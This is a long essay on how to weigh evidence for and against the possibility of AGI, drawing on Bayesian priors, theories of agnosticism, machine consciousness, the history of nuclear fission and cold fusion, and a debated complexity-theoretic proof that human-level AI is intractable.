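Many people respond to forecasts of very powerful AI with the maxim that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. In *Forecasting transformative AI* (2021), Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, accepts the maxim but argues that predicting such AI in the next few decades is less extraordinary than it seems. He defines "transformative AI" as AI powerful enough to bring about a qualitatively different future, and focuses mainly on systems that could do essentially all the human work needed to speed up science and technology. He put the probability of transformative AI at more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two thirds by 2100.

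Karnofsky admits his own first reaction to such forecasts was that they were too wild. He suspects people react this way when a simple way of looking at a claim makes it very improbable. If a founder says her startup will be the next Google, listeners think of the enormous number of startups that were not. That gives them a low prior, and the burden of proof is on her to explain what makes her company different.

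To meet the burden of proof under Bayes' rule, the evidence must have a likelihood ratio equal to the odds someone wants to reach divided by the odds she starts from. Karnofsky discusses several possible starting points, including one from a report that deliberately uses very little information: how long people have been trying to build AGI, how much effort they have put in, and the fact that they had not succeeded by 2021. Its best estimates of the probability of AGI were 8% by 2036, 13% by 2060 and 20% by 2100.

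Another way to set a prior is to count centuries. He thinks there is a 15 to 30% chance that this is the most important century, in one sense or another. If humanity's future is as long as its past, there are between 1,000 and 100,000 centuries in total, and most of them cannot be the most important. After allowing for how recently civilisation began, he settles on a prior of about 1 in 1,000. The table shows the evidence needed in each case, using the lowest figure wherever he gives a range.

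| Claim | Prior | Karnofsky's probability | Likelihood ratio needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformative AI by 2036 | 8% | 10% | 1.3 |
| Transformative AI by 2060 | 13% | 50% | 6.7 |
| Transformative AI by 2100 | 20% | 67% | 8 |
| This is the most important century | 0.1% | 15% | 176 |
| The same, from the least favourable count | 0.001% | 15% | about 17,600 |

The first three rows are approximate, because their priors are for AGI, and transformative AI might arrive without AGI. Even so, a ratio of 8 is not extraordinary. An observation provides that ratio if it is 80% probable when the claim is true and 10% probable when it is false. The claim about the most important century needs far stronger evidence. Karnofsky points to several ways this century is unusual, including that the world economy has grown more in the last two centuries than in all earlier history.

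How extraordinary a claim is thus depends on the prior, and people can disagree about which prior to use. A critic might start from economic growth, which has been a few per cent a year for over 200 years and has shown no sign of speeding up, whereas transformative AI might mean growth of 100% a year or more. Karnofsky calls this a reasonable perspective and says it makes him especially sceptical of forecasts of transformative AI by 2036. But he replies that growth has mostly accelerated over the whole of economic history, so the last two centuries may be a poor guide.

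He also complains that some sceptical priors are too general. Someone will presumably live in the most important century, and it seems dangerous to him to follow a rule that would reliably lead those people to deny that they do. This is a good reason not to treat any prior as final, but it doesn't justify dropping the prior, because a rule that is wrong about one century in a thousand is right about the other 999. To show that this century is the exception, he needs evidence that distinguishes it from the others, and most of his essay presents such evidence.

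Karnofsky gives transformative AI a 50% probability of arriving by 2060, explains how he reached that figure and discusses what counts against it. This is an open-minded position, not a positive belief that it will arrive by then.

### What suspending judgement involves

Being agnostic about a question means taking a neutral position on it, which requires more than considering the question and lacking a belief about the answer. Someone who has just begun to think about whether AGI is possible when a phone call interrupts her has considered the question and may have no belief about it, but she has not yet taken a neutral position.

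Friedman concludes that suspending judgement is an attitude in its own right, directed at a question. A believer accepts the claim that someone will build AGI, while an agnostic treats the question of whether someone will build it as unsettled. On this view, people can have reasons for agnosticism, such as poor evidence, and it is natural for agnostics to keep inquiring.

Friedman combines claims to argue against a rival view that identifies agnosticism with a middling credence, around 0.5. Suppose someone has ten sealed jars of coins and no idea whether the number of coins in any of them is odd or even. She suspends judgement about each jar, with a credence of 0.5 that its number is even. Her credence that all ten numbers are even must then be 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.001. She has no more evidence about the ten jars together than about each one, so it seems she could reasonably suspend judgement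 about whether all ten numbers are even, though her credence that they are is far from 0.5.

Defenders of the rival view can reply that she should disbelieve that all ten numbers are even, since the odds against it are about a thousand to one. But treating a very high credence as enough for belief leads to inconsistent beliefs in a lottery. If a million players hold one ticket each and exactly one will win, an observer's credence that a particular player, Sue, will lose is 0.999999. If that is enough for belief, he should believe of each player that they will lose. Together, these beliefs imply that nobody will win, which he knows to be false. Some philosophers find this harmless, because no sensible person thinks that all her beliefs are true, but others, including Graham Oppy, find it unacceptable.

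If Friedman is right, this explains how two people can both have a credence of 0.85 that someone will eventually build AGI when only one of them believes it. The believer treats the question as settled and plans accordingly, while the other still treats it as open, as Sagan did with extraterrestrial intelligence.

### Why agnosticism is not 50%

Even an agnostic who favours neither side cannot give every open claim a credence of 0.5. Suppose she has no idea whether anyone will build AGI and divides her credence equally among the possibilities. If she lists them as "yes" and "no", each gets one half. If she lists them as "by 2050", "later" and "never", each gets one third, so her credence that someone will ever build it rises to two thirds. If she splits "later" into "by 2100" and "after 2100", it rises to three quarters. Her credence rises because she has listed the possibilities differently,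 although she has learned nothing new about AI.

She might try to avoid this by giving each claim a credence of 0.5 separately. But if she has a credence of 0.5 that someone will build AGI by 2050, and also 0.5 that someone will ever build it, she gives no probability to it first being built after 2050. Although she claims to have no opinion, she would be certain that if AGI does not arrive by 2050, it never will.

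Flew makes a related objection to Pascal's wager, the argument that believing in God is the prudent bet when nobody can know whether he exists. Pascal treated Catholicism and atheism as the only two options. Flew replies that infinitely many other possible religions could promise heaven and threaten hell, so total ignorance gives no reason to consider only these two.

### A range of credences

Some philosophers respond to these difficulties by no longer using a single number to represent an opinion. Bas van Fraassen proposed that an agnostic's opinion is vague, and that a range of credences represents it better. Alan Hájek examined in 1998 how this proposal fits with Bayesian updating. James Joyce has since defended using a set of credence functions to represent a person's opinion when her evidence is too poor to justify a single function. If the functions in her set give probabilities from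 0.2 to 0.7 that someone will build AGI by 2050, she regards that claim as more probable than any claim they all put below 0.2, but takes no definite view on whether it is more probable than a fair coin landing heads.

A range of credences handles the problem of the lists well, because an agnostic no longer has to choose between one half, one third and one quarter. It also distinguishes someone who knows a coin is fair, and so has a credence of exactly 0.5 in heads, from someone who has no idea how the coin is weighted.

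When new evidence arrives, each committee member updates by Bayes' rule, and the new range runs from the lowest result to the highest. Suppose one observation has a likelihood ratio of 1,000 in favour of a claim, which is very strong evidence, and another, a failed search, has a ratio of 0.1. Each row below starts again from the range on the left.

| Range before | After a ratio of 1,000 | After a ratio of 0.1 |
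|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 0.9 | 0.991 to 0.9999 | 0.011 to 0.474 |
| 0.001 to 0.999 | 0.500 to 0.999999 | 0.0001 to 0.990 |
| 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |

The bottom row represents total agnosticism, and the evidence has no effect on it. The reason is that for any credence *q* that someone might hold after the observation, there is a starting credence *p* that leads to it. With a likelihood ratio of *L*, it is:

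p = q ÷ [q + L × (1 − q)]

For example, if *L* is 1,000 and *q* is 0.01, *p* is about 0.00001. A range from 0 to 1 includes that starting point, so some member of the committee has a credence of only 0.01 after the observation. The same is true for every other value of *q*, so the range is as wide as before. Evidence a million times stronger would only move the starting point closer to 0. Only an observation that would be impossible if the claim were true, or impossible if it were false, could narrow the range.

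A total agnostic about AGI would therefore learn nothing from ordinary evidence. She could watch AI systems fail every test for a century, or pass nearly all of them, and her probability range would still run from 0 to 1. This makes total agnosticism different from having an open mind.

Joyce recognises the difficulty. The obvious remedy is to leave out the most extreme credences, and learning then works, as the first two rows of the table show. But someone who starts with the range 0.001 to 0.999 has ruled out a credence of one in a million, and needs a reason for doing so. Kipping's astronomers had the same problem when they tried to justify a ceiling on the rate of false alarms. Another option is to dismiss committee members whose predictions turn out badly, but this means adding a rule to Bayes' and deciding how badly a member must do before being dismissed. Either way, anyone who wants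 to learn from evidence has to start with some opinion, even a very weak one.

### Agnosticism about conscious machines

In *Agnosticism About Artificial Consciousness*, McClelland (2024) defends a particularly thorough agnosticism about whether an AI could be conscious, in the sense that there would be something it is like to be that system. He imagines a "Challenger-AI" that works on the same principles as current systems and has every feature on a 2023 list of possible signs of consciousness, which researchers drew from several scientific theories. In an animal, these features would be strong evidence of consciousness.

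His first premise is that nobody has a deep explanation of consciousness, one that shows why a given brain process comes with experience when it might have occurred without any. His second is that without one, nobody can justify a verdict on the Challenger-AI.

McClelland uses global workspace theory for the second premise. On this theory, a mental state becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to many of its processes at once. The experiments that support the theory were done on people, and their results fit equally well with the hypothesis that a global workspace is enough for consciousness wherever it occurs and the hypothesis that it produces consciousness only in a living organism. These hypotheses give opposite answers for the Challenger-AI, and McClelland argues that we cannot tell from the evidence which is right. He calls this obstacle an epistemic wall. Biological theories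 face it too, because showing how organisms achieve consciousness doesn't show that nothing else can.

McClelland thinks the evidence supports no level of confidence either way. Many writers on the subject say they are unsure and then cautiously favour one side, and he thinks even this is too much. He takes inspiration from Huxley, who wrote in 1884 that he found the unsupported claims of religion's critics more offensive than those of the orthodox, because the critics professed to be guided by science.

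McClelland argues that this standard doesn't require agnosticism about chimpanzees, because our evidence about consciousness extends to organisms with brains like ours. He also thinks it reasonable to deny that the language models of 2024 were conscious. Their humanlike reports of experience were not good evidence of consciousness, because they came from a process quite unlike the one in people.

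McClelland's argument is weakest in its claim that the usual signs of consciousness are no evidence at all in a machine. He notes that the neuroscientist Megan Peters has suggested instead that the prior for consciousness falls gradually as a creature becomes less like a human. On her view, the signs would still be weaker evidence in a machine, and a cautious opinion would be justified. McClelland insists that the difference is one of kind, but his two hypotheses about the workspace do not establish this. They show that the evidence cannot settle which of them is true, but people can still reasonably give credences to both.

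McClelland thinks that the available signs of consciousness should not change anyone's confidence about a Challenger-AI. If he is right, a range from 0 to 1 would be a natural way to represent his position, and it would be less of a problem than usual that such signs do not narrow the range. A deep explanation would provide the necessary and sufficient conditions for consciousness, so researchers could check whether a machine met them. Only decisive evidence of this kind narrows a total agnostic's range. McClelland sees no sign that science is close to finding such an explanation, though he does not claim that it never will.

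He also shows that people can make some decisions without a credence. Even if nobody can tell whether a machine is conscious, researchers might work out whether its states would be pleasant or unpleasant if it were. He recommends not building machines whose states would be unpleasant. Developers could then avoid the risk of creating a machine that suffers without first deciding how likely it is to be conscious.

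Most definitions of AGI concern what a system can do, so McClelland's argument does not automatically carry over to AGI. His argument is about consciousness, of which a machine's behaviour is at best a sign, and the dispute is over whether that sign can be trusted outside living things. If AGI means matching people across almost all cognitive tasks, a system that does so is an AGI, whether or not it is alive or has experiences. Testers can make mistakes, such as using questions the system saw in training, but they can correct these with better tests. A definition that also required consciousness would bring McClelland's problem back.

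People are the only undisputed examples of general intelligence. As long as no AGI exists, it is fair to ask how anyone can extend what we know about brains to machines and claim that AGI is possible in principle. Building one would answer that question, but McClelland's question would remain open even if a Challenger-AI existed.

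## Nuclear energy before 1942 and how to treat an unproven technology

Physicists in the early 1930s knew that atoms contain enormous amounts of energy, because radioactive elements slowly give it off. They did not know whether anyone could release that energy fast enough to use it. AGI raises a similar question, because we know from brains that general intelligence is possible but not whether anyone can build it. Physicists settled the nuclear question within a decade, and their letters, patents and interviews show what people had reason to think at each stage.

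### What Rutherford called moonshine

In 1932 John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton, who worked in Ernest Rutherford's laboratory at Cambridge, used a machine to fire protons at lithium and split its nuclei in two. Each split released far more energy than the proton had carried, and the press predicted an end to manual labour. But Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, told a scientific meeting in Leicester on 11 September 1933 that people who expected to get power from atoms were talking moonshine.

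He had good evidence against this method. As Badash, Hodes and Tiddens explain in *Nuclear Fission* (1986), splitting a lithium nucleus released about 17 million electron volts, but only one proton in 100 million split one. If each proton carried a million electron volts, the machine used about six million times as much energy as it released.

Reports of the remark differ on how much Rutherford rejected. In the version Badash and colleagues quote, he dismissed only the idea of using atomic energy "with the means at present at our disposal and with our present knowledge". The report in *The Times*, reproduced in Backreaction's *Advent calendar #23* (2011), has no such qualification, although the remark follows a comment on how inefficient the proton method was. According to a cable printed in New Zealand as the Ashburton Guardian's *Splitting the Atom* (1933), he said experiments had proved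 hopes of using atomic energy to be moonshine. In a 1939 biography, he says physicists are "not likely ever" to control atomic energy well enough for it to have commercial value.

The first version, about the methods of 1933, was correct. The last is that no one would ever succeed, and the failure of one method is only weak evidence for that. A physicist who had seen Rutherford's figures could reasonably have had a credence below 0.01 that proton beams would ever produce useful power, and a credence of 0.1 or even 0.5 that some other method would. Europhysics News (2011) similarly judges that Rutherford was right about single reactions, and that useful power required a chain reaction.

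Rutherford also argued from absence of evidence. He once told the chemist Arthur Smithells not to worry about atoms disintegrating on a large scale, because if it were feasible it would already have happened on such an old planet. Otto Frisch, who helped to explain fission, reasoned similarly in 1939 that uranium could not release enough neutrons for a chain reaction, because otherwise uranium deposits would not have survived. Both men assumed that anything engineers could do with uranium would also happen in the ground. But today's ore contains too little uranium-235 and too many impurities to sustain a chain reaction, and engineers can overcome both problems. In 1972 French scientists discovered that uranium deposits at Oklo in Gabon had in fact sustained chain reactions about two billion years ago, when natural uranium contained more uranium-235.

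According to Backreaction, the historian John Jenkin thinks Rutherford foresaw a terrible weapon and deliberately played down atomic energy to delay it. Some of Rutherford's other remarks support this. In 1916 he said he hoped nobody would learn to release the energy until people could live in peace, and around 1930 he told a senior defence official that nuclear research might one day matter to the country's defence. But in a public lecture in 1936 he said that slow neutrons opened up new possibilities, which he would have been unlikely to say if he was trying to hide them. If Jenkin is right, the moonshine remark is poor evidence of what Rutherford believed.

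### Szilard's search for an element

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Germany that spring, read about the speech in a London newspaper. In *Reminiscences* (1968), he recalls that an idea came to him as he crossed Southampton Row. If some element released two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, a large enough mass of it could sustain a chain reaction. One neutron would lead to two, then four, and after 20 steps about a million. Nuclei would not repel the neutrons as they repel protons, because neutrons have no electric charge.

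He now had a mechanism but no evidence that any element behaved this way. Still, anyone with a source of neutrons could easily test the 92 known elements and rule them out one at a time. A credence of 0.1 or 0.2 would have been reasonable in 1934, and so would suspending judgement. The Soviet physicist Lev Landau said that year that someone who found a reaction of this kind would be "all set". In 1936 Niels Bohr, the leading theorist of the atom, told the Danish academy that practical nuclear energy seemed more remote the more physicists learned.

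Szilard applied for a patent in March 1934. He had read *The World Set Free*, a novel by H. G. Wells in which atomic bombs destroy the world's major cities, so he later assigned the patent to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. His main candidate was beryllium, because its published mass suggested that its nucleus could break apart and release a neutron. This was wrong because of an error in the published mass of helium. He also wanted to hire someone to test every element, at a cost of about £2,000. The chemist Chaim Weizmann tried to raise the money but failed.

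In 1938 Szilard spent two weeks experimenting on indium, which had also looked promising, and found that neutrons did not split it. He gave up the idea of a chain reaction, and on 21 December he wrote to the Admiralty to withdraw the patent.

Two failed candidates out of 92 are weak evidence that no element would work. Suppose Szilard had started with a credence of 0.2 that exactly one element would work, and thought each equally likely. Ruling out two should have lowered his credence only to about 0.197. If he had thought there was a 40% chance that the right element, if it existed, was one of those two, his credence should have dropped to 0.13. He had better reasons to stop searching than to conclude that no element would work, since he had run out of promising candidates and nobody would pay to test the rest.

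One of the elements he had not tested was uranium, although his 1934 application had named it as unstable enough to be a possibility.

### Fission and Fermi's ten per cent

Enrico Fermi's group in Rome began firing neutrons at uranium in 1934. They detected several new radioactive substances and thought some were elements heavier than uranium. Meitner and Frisch (1939) explain in *Disintegration of Uranium by Neutrons* that researchers had always assumed the products must be close to uranium in atomic number. Physicists had been splitting uranium for four years without recognising it. The lack of reports of fission in those years was hardly evidence against it, because physicists were not looking for nuclei half the size of uranium's.

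In December 1938 the chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found that bombarding uranium with neutrons produced barium, which is only a little over half as heavy as uranium. Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch worked out that the uranium nucleus had split and released about 200 million electron volts, compared with only a few from burning a molecule of fuel. In *On the belated discovery of fission*, Pearson (2015) contrasts fission, which nobody had expected, with the Higgs boson, which physicists predicted long before they found it.

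This discovery was strong evidence that uranium could release large amounts of energy, but a chain reaction also required uranium to release spare neutrons. According to a physicist's recollection on Web of Stories, nobody knew at the end of January 1939 whether it did. Szilard, by then in New York, thought it very likely. He feared that Germany would build a bomb, so he asked Isidor Rabi, a physicist at Columbia University, to persuade Fermi to keep the subject secret.

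Rabi reported that Fermi had said "Nuts!" Szilard and Rabi went to Fermi's office to ask why. In Szilard's account, Fermi replied that there was a "remote possibility" that fission released neutrons and that someone could make a chain reaction. Rabi asked what he meant by remote, and Fermi said ten per cent. Rabi answered that ten per cent was not remote "if it means that we may die of it". He added that if he had pneumonia and a doctor gave him a ten per cent chance of dying, he would get excited about it.

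Szilard recorded this about two decades later, so the exact words may be unreliable. *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, a retelling from If Anyone Builds It written as part of an argument about AI, adds that Fermi reconsidered. Szilard instead recalls the conversation as the start of a lasting disagreement. Both men wanted to be conservative, but Fermi thought this meant playing down the possibility, while Szilard thought it meant assuming the worst and taking precautions.

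Fermi still set up an experiment to look for the neutrons. Szilard borrowed $2,000 from a friend, rented a gram of radium to make a neutron source, and ran his own experiment with Walter Zinn on 3 March 1939. They saw the neutrons in one afternoon. Szilard said he had little doubt that night that "the world was headed for grief", according to OSTI's *Leo Szilard*, a US government history.

This was a far better test than the experiments on beryllium and indium. Suppose Fermi's 10% combined a 25% chance that fission released enough neutrons with a 40% chance that, if it did, someone could make a chain reaction. Finding the neutrons should then have raised his credence from 10% to 40%. If a reliable experiment had found none, his credence should have fallen almost to zero. Nobody had direct evidence of the neutrons before that afternoon, yet a few hours' work could have refuted the claim.

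The result left open whether anyone could build a reactor. That summer Fermi, Szilard and Herbert Anderson found that uranium in water released more neutrons than it absorbed, and they were inclined to think this would sustain a chain reaction. The physicist George Placzek pointed out their mistake. Using less water would reduce the number of neutrons the water absorbed, but the uranium would then absorb more. Szilard turned to graphite instead. Fermi's team built dozens of experimental stacks of uranium and graphite, and on 2 December 1942, in Chicago, they started a chain reaction, controlled it and shut it off.

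After that day, anyone who knew of the experiment should have had a credence close to 1 that people could make a controlled chain reaction. Claims that they could also build a bomb or a commercial power station went beyond what the experiment had shown. A reactor first produced electricity in 1951.

### Believing, pursuing and taking precautions

Fermi did not believe in a chain reaction when he set up his experiment, but he thought the idea was worth testing. In *Progress and Its Problems* (1977), the philosopher Larry Laudan distinguished accepting a theory from pursuing it. Scientists often work on a theory that has less evidence behind it than its rivals, and Laudan argued that this can be rational if the theory is making rapid progress. Without such work, new theories would rarely survive long enough for anyone to gather evidence for them. Taking precautions is a third attitude, which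 someone might adopt without believing the claim or wanting to investigate it, because the harm would be severe if it were true.

An expected-value calculation shows how these attitudes can differ at the same credence. The expected gain from an action is the credence multiplied by what the action would gain if the claim were true, minus what is given up to take it. In the invented figures below, which are all in the same units, each action gains nothing if the claim is false. If the claim is true, the precaution has an even chance of preventing a loss of 100, so it is worth 50.

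| Action | Cost | Gain if the claim is true | Expected gain at a credence of 0.1 | Credence needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run a small experiment | 1 | 50 | +4 | 0.02 |
| Take a precaution | 2 | 50 | +3 | 0.04 |
| Build a full-scale plant | 100 | 200 | −80 | 0.5 |

A person with a credence of 0.1 should therefore run the experiment and take the precaution, but should not build the plant. The precaution is worth its cost even though she expects it to be wasted nine times out of ten. If it cost 6 instead of 2, she should refuse it.

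British officials acted on this kind of reasoning in April 1939. According to Badash and colleagues, the physicist George Thomson thought there was an even chance of getting power from uranium and a much smaller chance of a bomb. He and a colleague still alerted the government, and a minister asked other departments to secure as much Belgian uranium as they could. The request cost little and made sense even though several government advisers doubted that anyone could make a bomb.

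As a precaution, Szilard persuaded Fermi and others to delay publishing their neutron measurements, but Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris refused to wait. On 22 April 1939 the group published an estimate of 3.5 neutrons per fission (the true figure is about 2.5). Within a week two German chemists had written to their War Office about a possible explosive, and a government conference in Berlin had decided to obtain all the uranium in Germany. Szilard was right that publication could help Germany start a weapons programme, but secrecy could work only if every laboratory cooperated.

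A well-known weakness of this kind of calculation is that a large enough imagined loss can justify almost any precaution. If the loss is 100 billion units, a credence of one in a billion justifies spending nearly 50 units on the same precaution. Someone who argues from a huge loss therefore needs a reason for her credence as well. Fermi had such a reason in early 1939, because experiments had just shown that uranium nuclei split and release energy. Nobody yet knew whether they released enough neutrons for a chain reaction, or whether anyone could make one if they did, but physicists could test both.

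### The stories people retell

People often tell the story of Rutherford and Szilard to show that experts are too quick to dismiss new technologies. They remember it because the chain reaction worked. Suppose that experts dismissed 1,000 proposed technologies and 50 of them later succeeded. If writers retell 80% of the successes and 2% of the failures, readers will see 40 stories in which the experts were wrong and 19 in which they were right. About two thirds of the stories will be about technologies that succeeded, although only one in 20 of the dismissed technologies did.

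Hearing one more such story should barely change a reader's estimate of how often dismissed technologies succeed. Even if only one in 100 succeeded, 1,000 dismissed technologies would produce ten successes to write about. The reader would therefore expect to hear such stories whether the rate was high or low, which means the likelihood ratio is close to 1.

The case for small precautions does not depend on how the story ended. Rabi's answer to Fermi would have been just as sensible if uranium had turned out to release no spare neutrons. But the calculation depends on people's credences, which selection bias can make too high. Suppose only one in 100 dismissed technologies succeeds, but someone who has read too many stories about Szilard gives each a credence of 0.1. She calculates an expected gain of +3 each time she takes the precaution in the table, when the actual expected gain is −1.5.

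Four decades of predictions about atomic energy give a more balanced picture than the moonshine story alone. In 1900 the chemist Henry Carrington Bolton wondered whether discs of radium would light bicycle lamps. Francis Aston, who measured the masses of atoms, said in 1922 that fusing the hydrogen in a pint of water would release enough energy to drive a liner across the Atlantic and back. In 1933 Arno Brasch hoped to split atoms with lightning harnessed on a Swiss mountain. Radium bicycle lamps never came into use, lightning never led to nuclear power, and no power station yet runs on fusion. Even this sample is biased, since historians study early predictions about atomic energy partly because fission worked.

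### Cold fusion

In March 1989 two respected electrochemists at the University of Utah, Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons, announced that they had produced nuclear fusion in a jar at room temperature. They had used a palladium electrode to pass a current through heavy water, which contains the hydrogen isotope deuterium. They reported more heat than they thought any chemical reaction could explain.

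Other scientists could test this cheaply, and many did so within weeks. Testing the claim was reasonable even for physicists who gave it a 1% chance of being true, because a new source of energy would have been so valuable. But groups at Caltech, MIT and Britain's Harwell laboratory could not reproduce the effect. The lack of neutrons was particularly strong evidence against it. Ordinary deuterium fusion that produced one watt of heat would also release about a trillion neutrons per second, enough to kill anyone who worked beside the apparatus for long, yet Fleischmann and Pons were unharmed.

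Supporters replied that fusion inside palladium might produce heat without neutrons. This would explain the missing neutrons, but it made the claim less probable at the outset, because it now also required a nuclear reaction that nobody had seen. In November 1989 a panel for the US Department of Energy concluded that the evidence was unconvincing. It opposed a special research programme but was sympathetic to modest funding for a few well-designed experiments, so it rejected the claim while still thinking parts of it worth testing. A Google-funded group tried again and reported in 2019 that it had found no evidence of cold fusion.

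Cold fusion and the chain reaction are one failure and one success, picked with hindsight, so they do not show how often such claims succeed. A fair sample would include claims chosen without regard to how they turned out. A researcher could take every new technology that scientists publicly proposed or dismissed in, say, 1930, 1950 and 1970, define success for each, and check the results after 20 and 50 years. She would need to count unresolved claims separately, because a technology that has not arrived after 20 years may still do so. She should also record what evidence existed at the start, because a proposal with a plausible mechanism but no known material, like Szilard's in 1934, might succeed at a very different rate from one that contradicts well-tested physics.

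### The evidence dilemma

The 2026 *International AI Safety Report*, written by a large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes a similar problem for governments today, which it calls the "evidence dilemma". AI systems are improving quickly, but evidence about their risks is slow to appear and hard to assess. If governments wait for conclusive evidence, they may leave people unprotected.

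One serious objection to acting early is that governments may commit themselves to rules that do not work. A useless rule does some harm and no good, however likely the technology is to work. But this is a much better argument against permanent rules whose effects nobody can estimate than against measures that are easy to reverse. Fermi and Szilard could easily reverse their delay, because they had already sent their papers to a journal and asked it to hold them. Once Joliot's group published, they could release their own.

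## A claimed proof that human-level AI cannot be built in practice

When Rutherford dismissed proton beams as a source of power, he had figures to show that they would not work. Sceptics about AGI have usually had weaker evidence. They could point out that nobody had built an AGI, but somebody still might. A sound argument that nobody can build one would rule that out.

In 2024, a group of cognitive scientists and computer scientists claimed to have proved mathematically that creating systems with human-like or human-level cognition is computationally intractable (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*). By AGI they mean a human-level AI that can use any of its beliefs to solve any new problem. They wrote the paper partly to dissuade psychologists from treating engineered systems as models of the mind.

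### Dr Ingenia's problem

The proof concerns an imaginary engineer, Dr Ingenia, who wants to build a human-like AI by machine learning. Ingenia has an unlimited supply of error-free examples, each pairing a situation with something a person might do in it. She may use any learning method, including methods nobody has invented yet. The paper also assumes that human thought is a form of computation, so a program that behaves like a person must exist, and Ingenia only has to find it.

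The program can be a very poor imitation. Let B be the set of all possible behaviours, B_s the ones that people might show in situation s, and n the length of the description of a situation. Ingenia needs a program A, no longer than some limit K, for which:

Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s| ÷ |B| + ε(n)

The fraction on the right is the chance of picking a human-like behaviour at random, and ε(n) is a small margin above it. The margin may shrink as situations become more complex, but no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of n. Suppose there are 1,024 possible behaviours and people might show 64 of them, so random choice succeeds 6.25% of the time. If n is 100 and the margin is 1/n², Ingenia's program needs to succeed only 6.26% of the time. Ingenia's method may also fail on most attempts, as long as its chance of success does not shrink too fast.

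Computer scientists call a problem tractable if some method can solve it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of n, such as n³. For an intractable problem, the number of steps grows faster than any fixed power, for example as 2ⁿ. The table shows the difference for a computer that takes a billion steps a second.

| n | Time for n³ steps | Time for 2ⁿ steps |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 microsecond | 1 microsecond |
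| 50 | 0.1 milliseconds | 13 days |
| 100 | 1 millisecond | 40 trillion years |

An intractable problem can therefore be solvable in principle, and even easy when n is small, but impossible to solve in practice at a realistic size. Van Rooij and colleagues argue that Ingenia's problem is intractable because it is NP-hard, which means a fast method for it would provide a fast method for every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. The theorem therefore depends on the assumption that no such method exists, which most computer scientists believe but nobody has proved.

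### How the proof works

The proof tries to show that anyone who could solve Ingenia's problem quickly could also solve a puzzle called Perfect-vs-Chance, which the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara showed in 2022 to be intractable. In this puzzle, a solver receives strings of bits, each labeled 0 or 1. She knows that either some efficient program below a certain size predicts every label correctly, or no program below that size does noticeably better than guessing. She has to work out which is true.

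Now suppose Ingenia has a fast learning method. The solver runs it on her puzzle, treating the strings as situations and the labels as behaviours, and tests the resulting program on new strings. If a perfect program exists, the method should sometimes find a program that beats guessing. If no program beats guessing, the method cannot find one.

Suppose, for example, that the method works on one run in ten, and that a successful run produces a program that predicts 51% of the labels. If the solver runs it 100 times, the chance that it never works is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 38,000. Testing each program on 100,000 new strings is enough to distinguish 51% from 50%. The solver would then have solved an intractable puzzle quickly, which is a contradiction, so Ingenia cannot have a fast learning method.

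From this, van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI system built in the next few decades or so is astronomically unlikely to be anything like a human mind. They call such systems "decoys" and say they go wrong in exponentially many situations, however impressive they appear. They also don't think engineers could succeed by building human abilities one at a time, because quickly building the parts and quickly joining them would be a quick solution to the whole problem.

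### Guerzhoy's reply

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, argues that the proof switches from one kind of data to another partway through. Ingenia's examples come from human behaviour, but the labelled strings in the puzzle can follow any pattern that a computer can generate efficiently. A method might learn human behaviour well and still fail on the puzzle. In that case the solver could not use it, and there would be no contradiction.

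The proof works if Ingenia's method has to learn any such pattern, and the paper's appendix requires it to learn "regardless of the distribution". But then the theorem shows only that some patterns are too hard to learn from examples, which computer scientists have known since the 1980s. Cryptographers rely on such patterns. They design functions that a computer can run easily but whose output looks random to anyone trying to predict it.

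Human behaviour is far from arbitrary. A record of people's chess moves, for example, follows the rules of chess, and photographs have a structure that random dots lack. Guerzhoy points out that replacing "AGI" in the proof with "recognising the images in ImageNet", a large collection of labelled photographs, would not change the mathematics. The proof would then show that no one can train a computer to do this in practice, although researchers did so in 2012. It would also rule out training a computer to tell dark images from bright ones.

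He compares the mistake to one about logic puzzles. Deciding whether some assignment of true and false to a formula's variables makes the formula true is NP-complete, so probably no fast method works for every formula. But a fast method does exist for formulas whose clauses have only two variables each. Showing that human behaviour is hard to learn therefore requires examining human behaviour, just as showing that a particular formula is hard requires examining that formula.

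According to Guerzhoy, anyone trying to repair the proof would need a precise mathematical definition of human-like behaviour, which nobody has. They would also have to allow for a learning method's inductive bias, its built-in tendency to favour some patterns over others. Researchers succeeded with ImageNet, for example, by using a type of neural network whose bias suits photographs.

One could also try to repair the proof by arguing that people can carry out any algorithm, including ones whose results nobody can learn to predict. He replies that people have limited memories and do long calculations on paper. If the examples include the written steps, learning may become much easier. Without those steps, the problem may be hard only for the uninteresting reason that information is missing, just as nobody can predict a coded message without the secret key.

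The objection is strong because the practical conclusion depends entirely on human behaviour being one of the hard cases. It doesn't show that engineers will succeed, and Guerzhoy says so. He has not proved that human behaviour is learnable, and he allows that nobody may ever find the right inductive bias.

In *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Van Rooij and Guest again cite the theorem to support the claim that AI systems cannot realistically approximate human cognition in a reliable, domain-general way. *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (2026), which Guerzhoy hosts on his university page, sorts sceptical arguments by the kind of limitation they claim, such as problems that no computer can solve or patterns that no method can learn. It concludes that even the arguments that can be stated mathematically are "far from admitting proof", usually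 because cognitive science is not advanced enough or because results about the hardest cases do not apply to typical ones.

### What the theorem would show if it were sound

Even a sound theorem would not show that human-level AI is impossible in principle. Van Rooij and colleagues grant that a computer could in principle reproduce human cognition, and quote the philosopher Jerry Fodor's remark that flying pigs are possible in principle too.

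The theorem would count most strongly against the arrival claim and claims that someone will build AGI within the next few decades, because today's leading systems learn largely from records of human behaviour. It would make the eventual claim less probable without refuting it. Ingenia may use any method, but has only samples of behaviour to work from. The theorem would not apply to an engineer who could copy the wiring of a brain, because she would have different information.

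Van Rooij and colleagues also argue that nobody can call AGI inevitable without a tractable procedure that is sure to find it. This is a fair point against people who say AGI is inevitable, but it doesn't affect someone who gives AGI a credence of 0.5.

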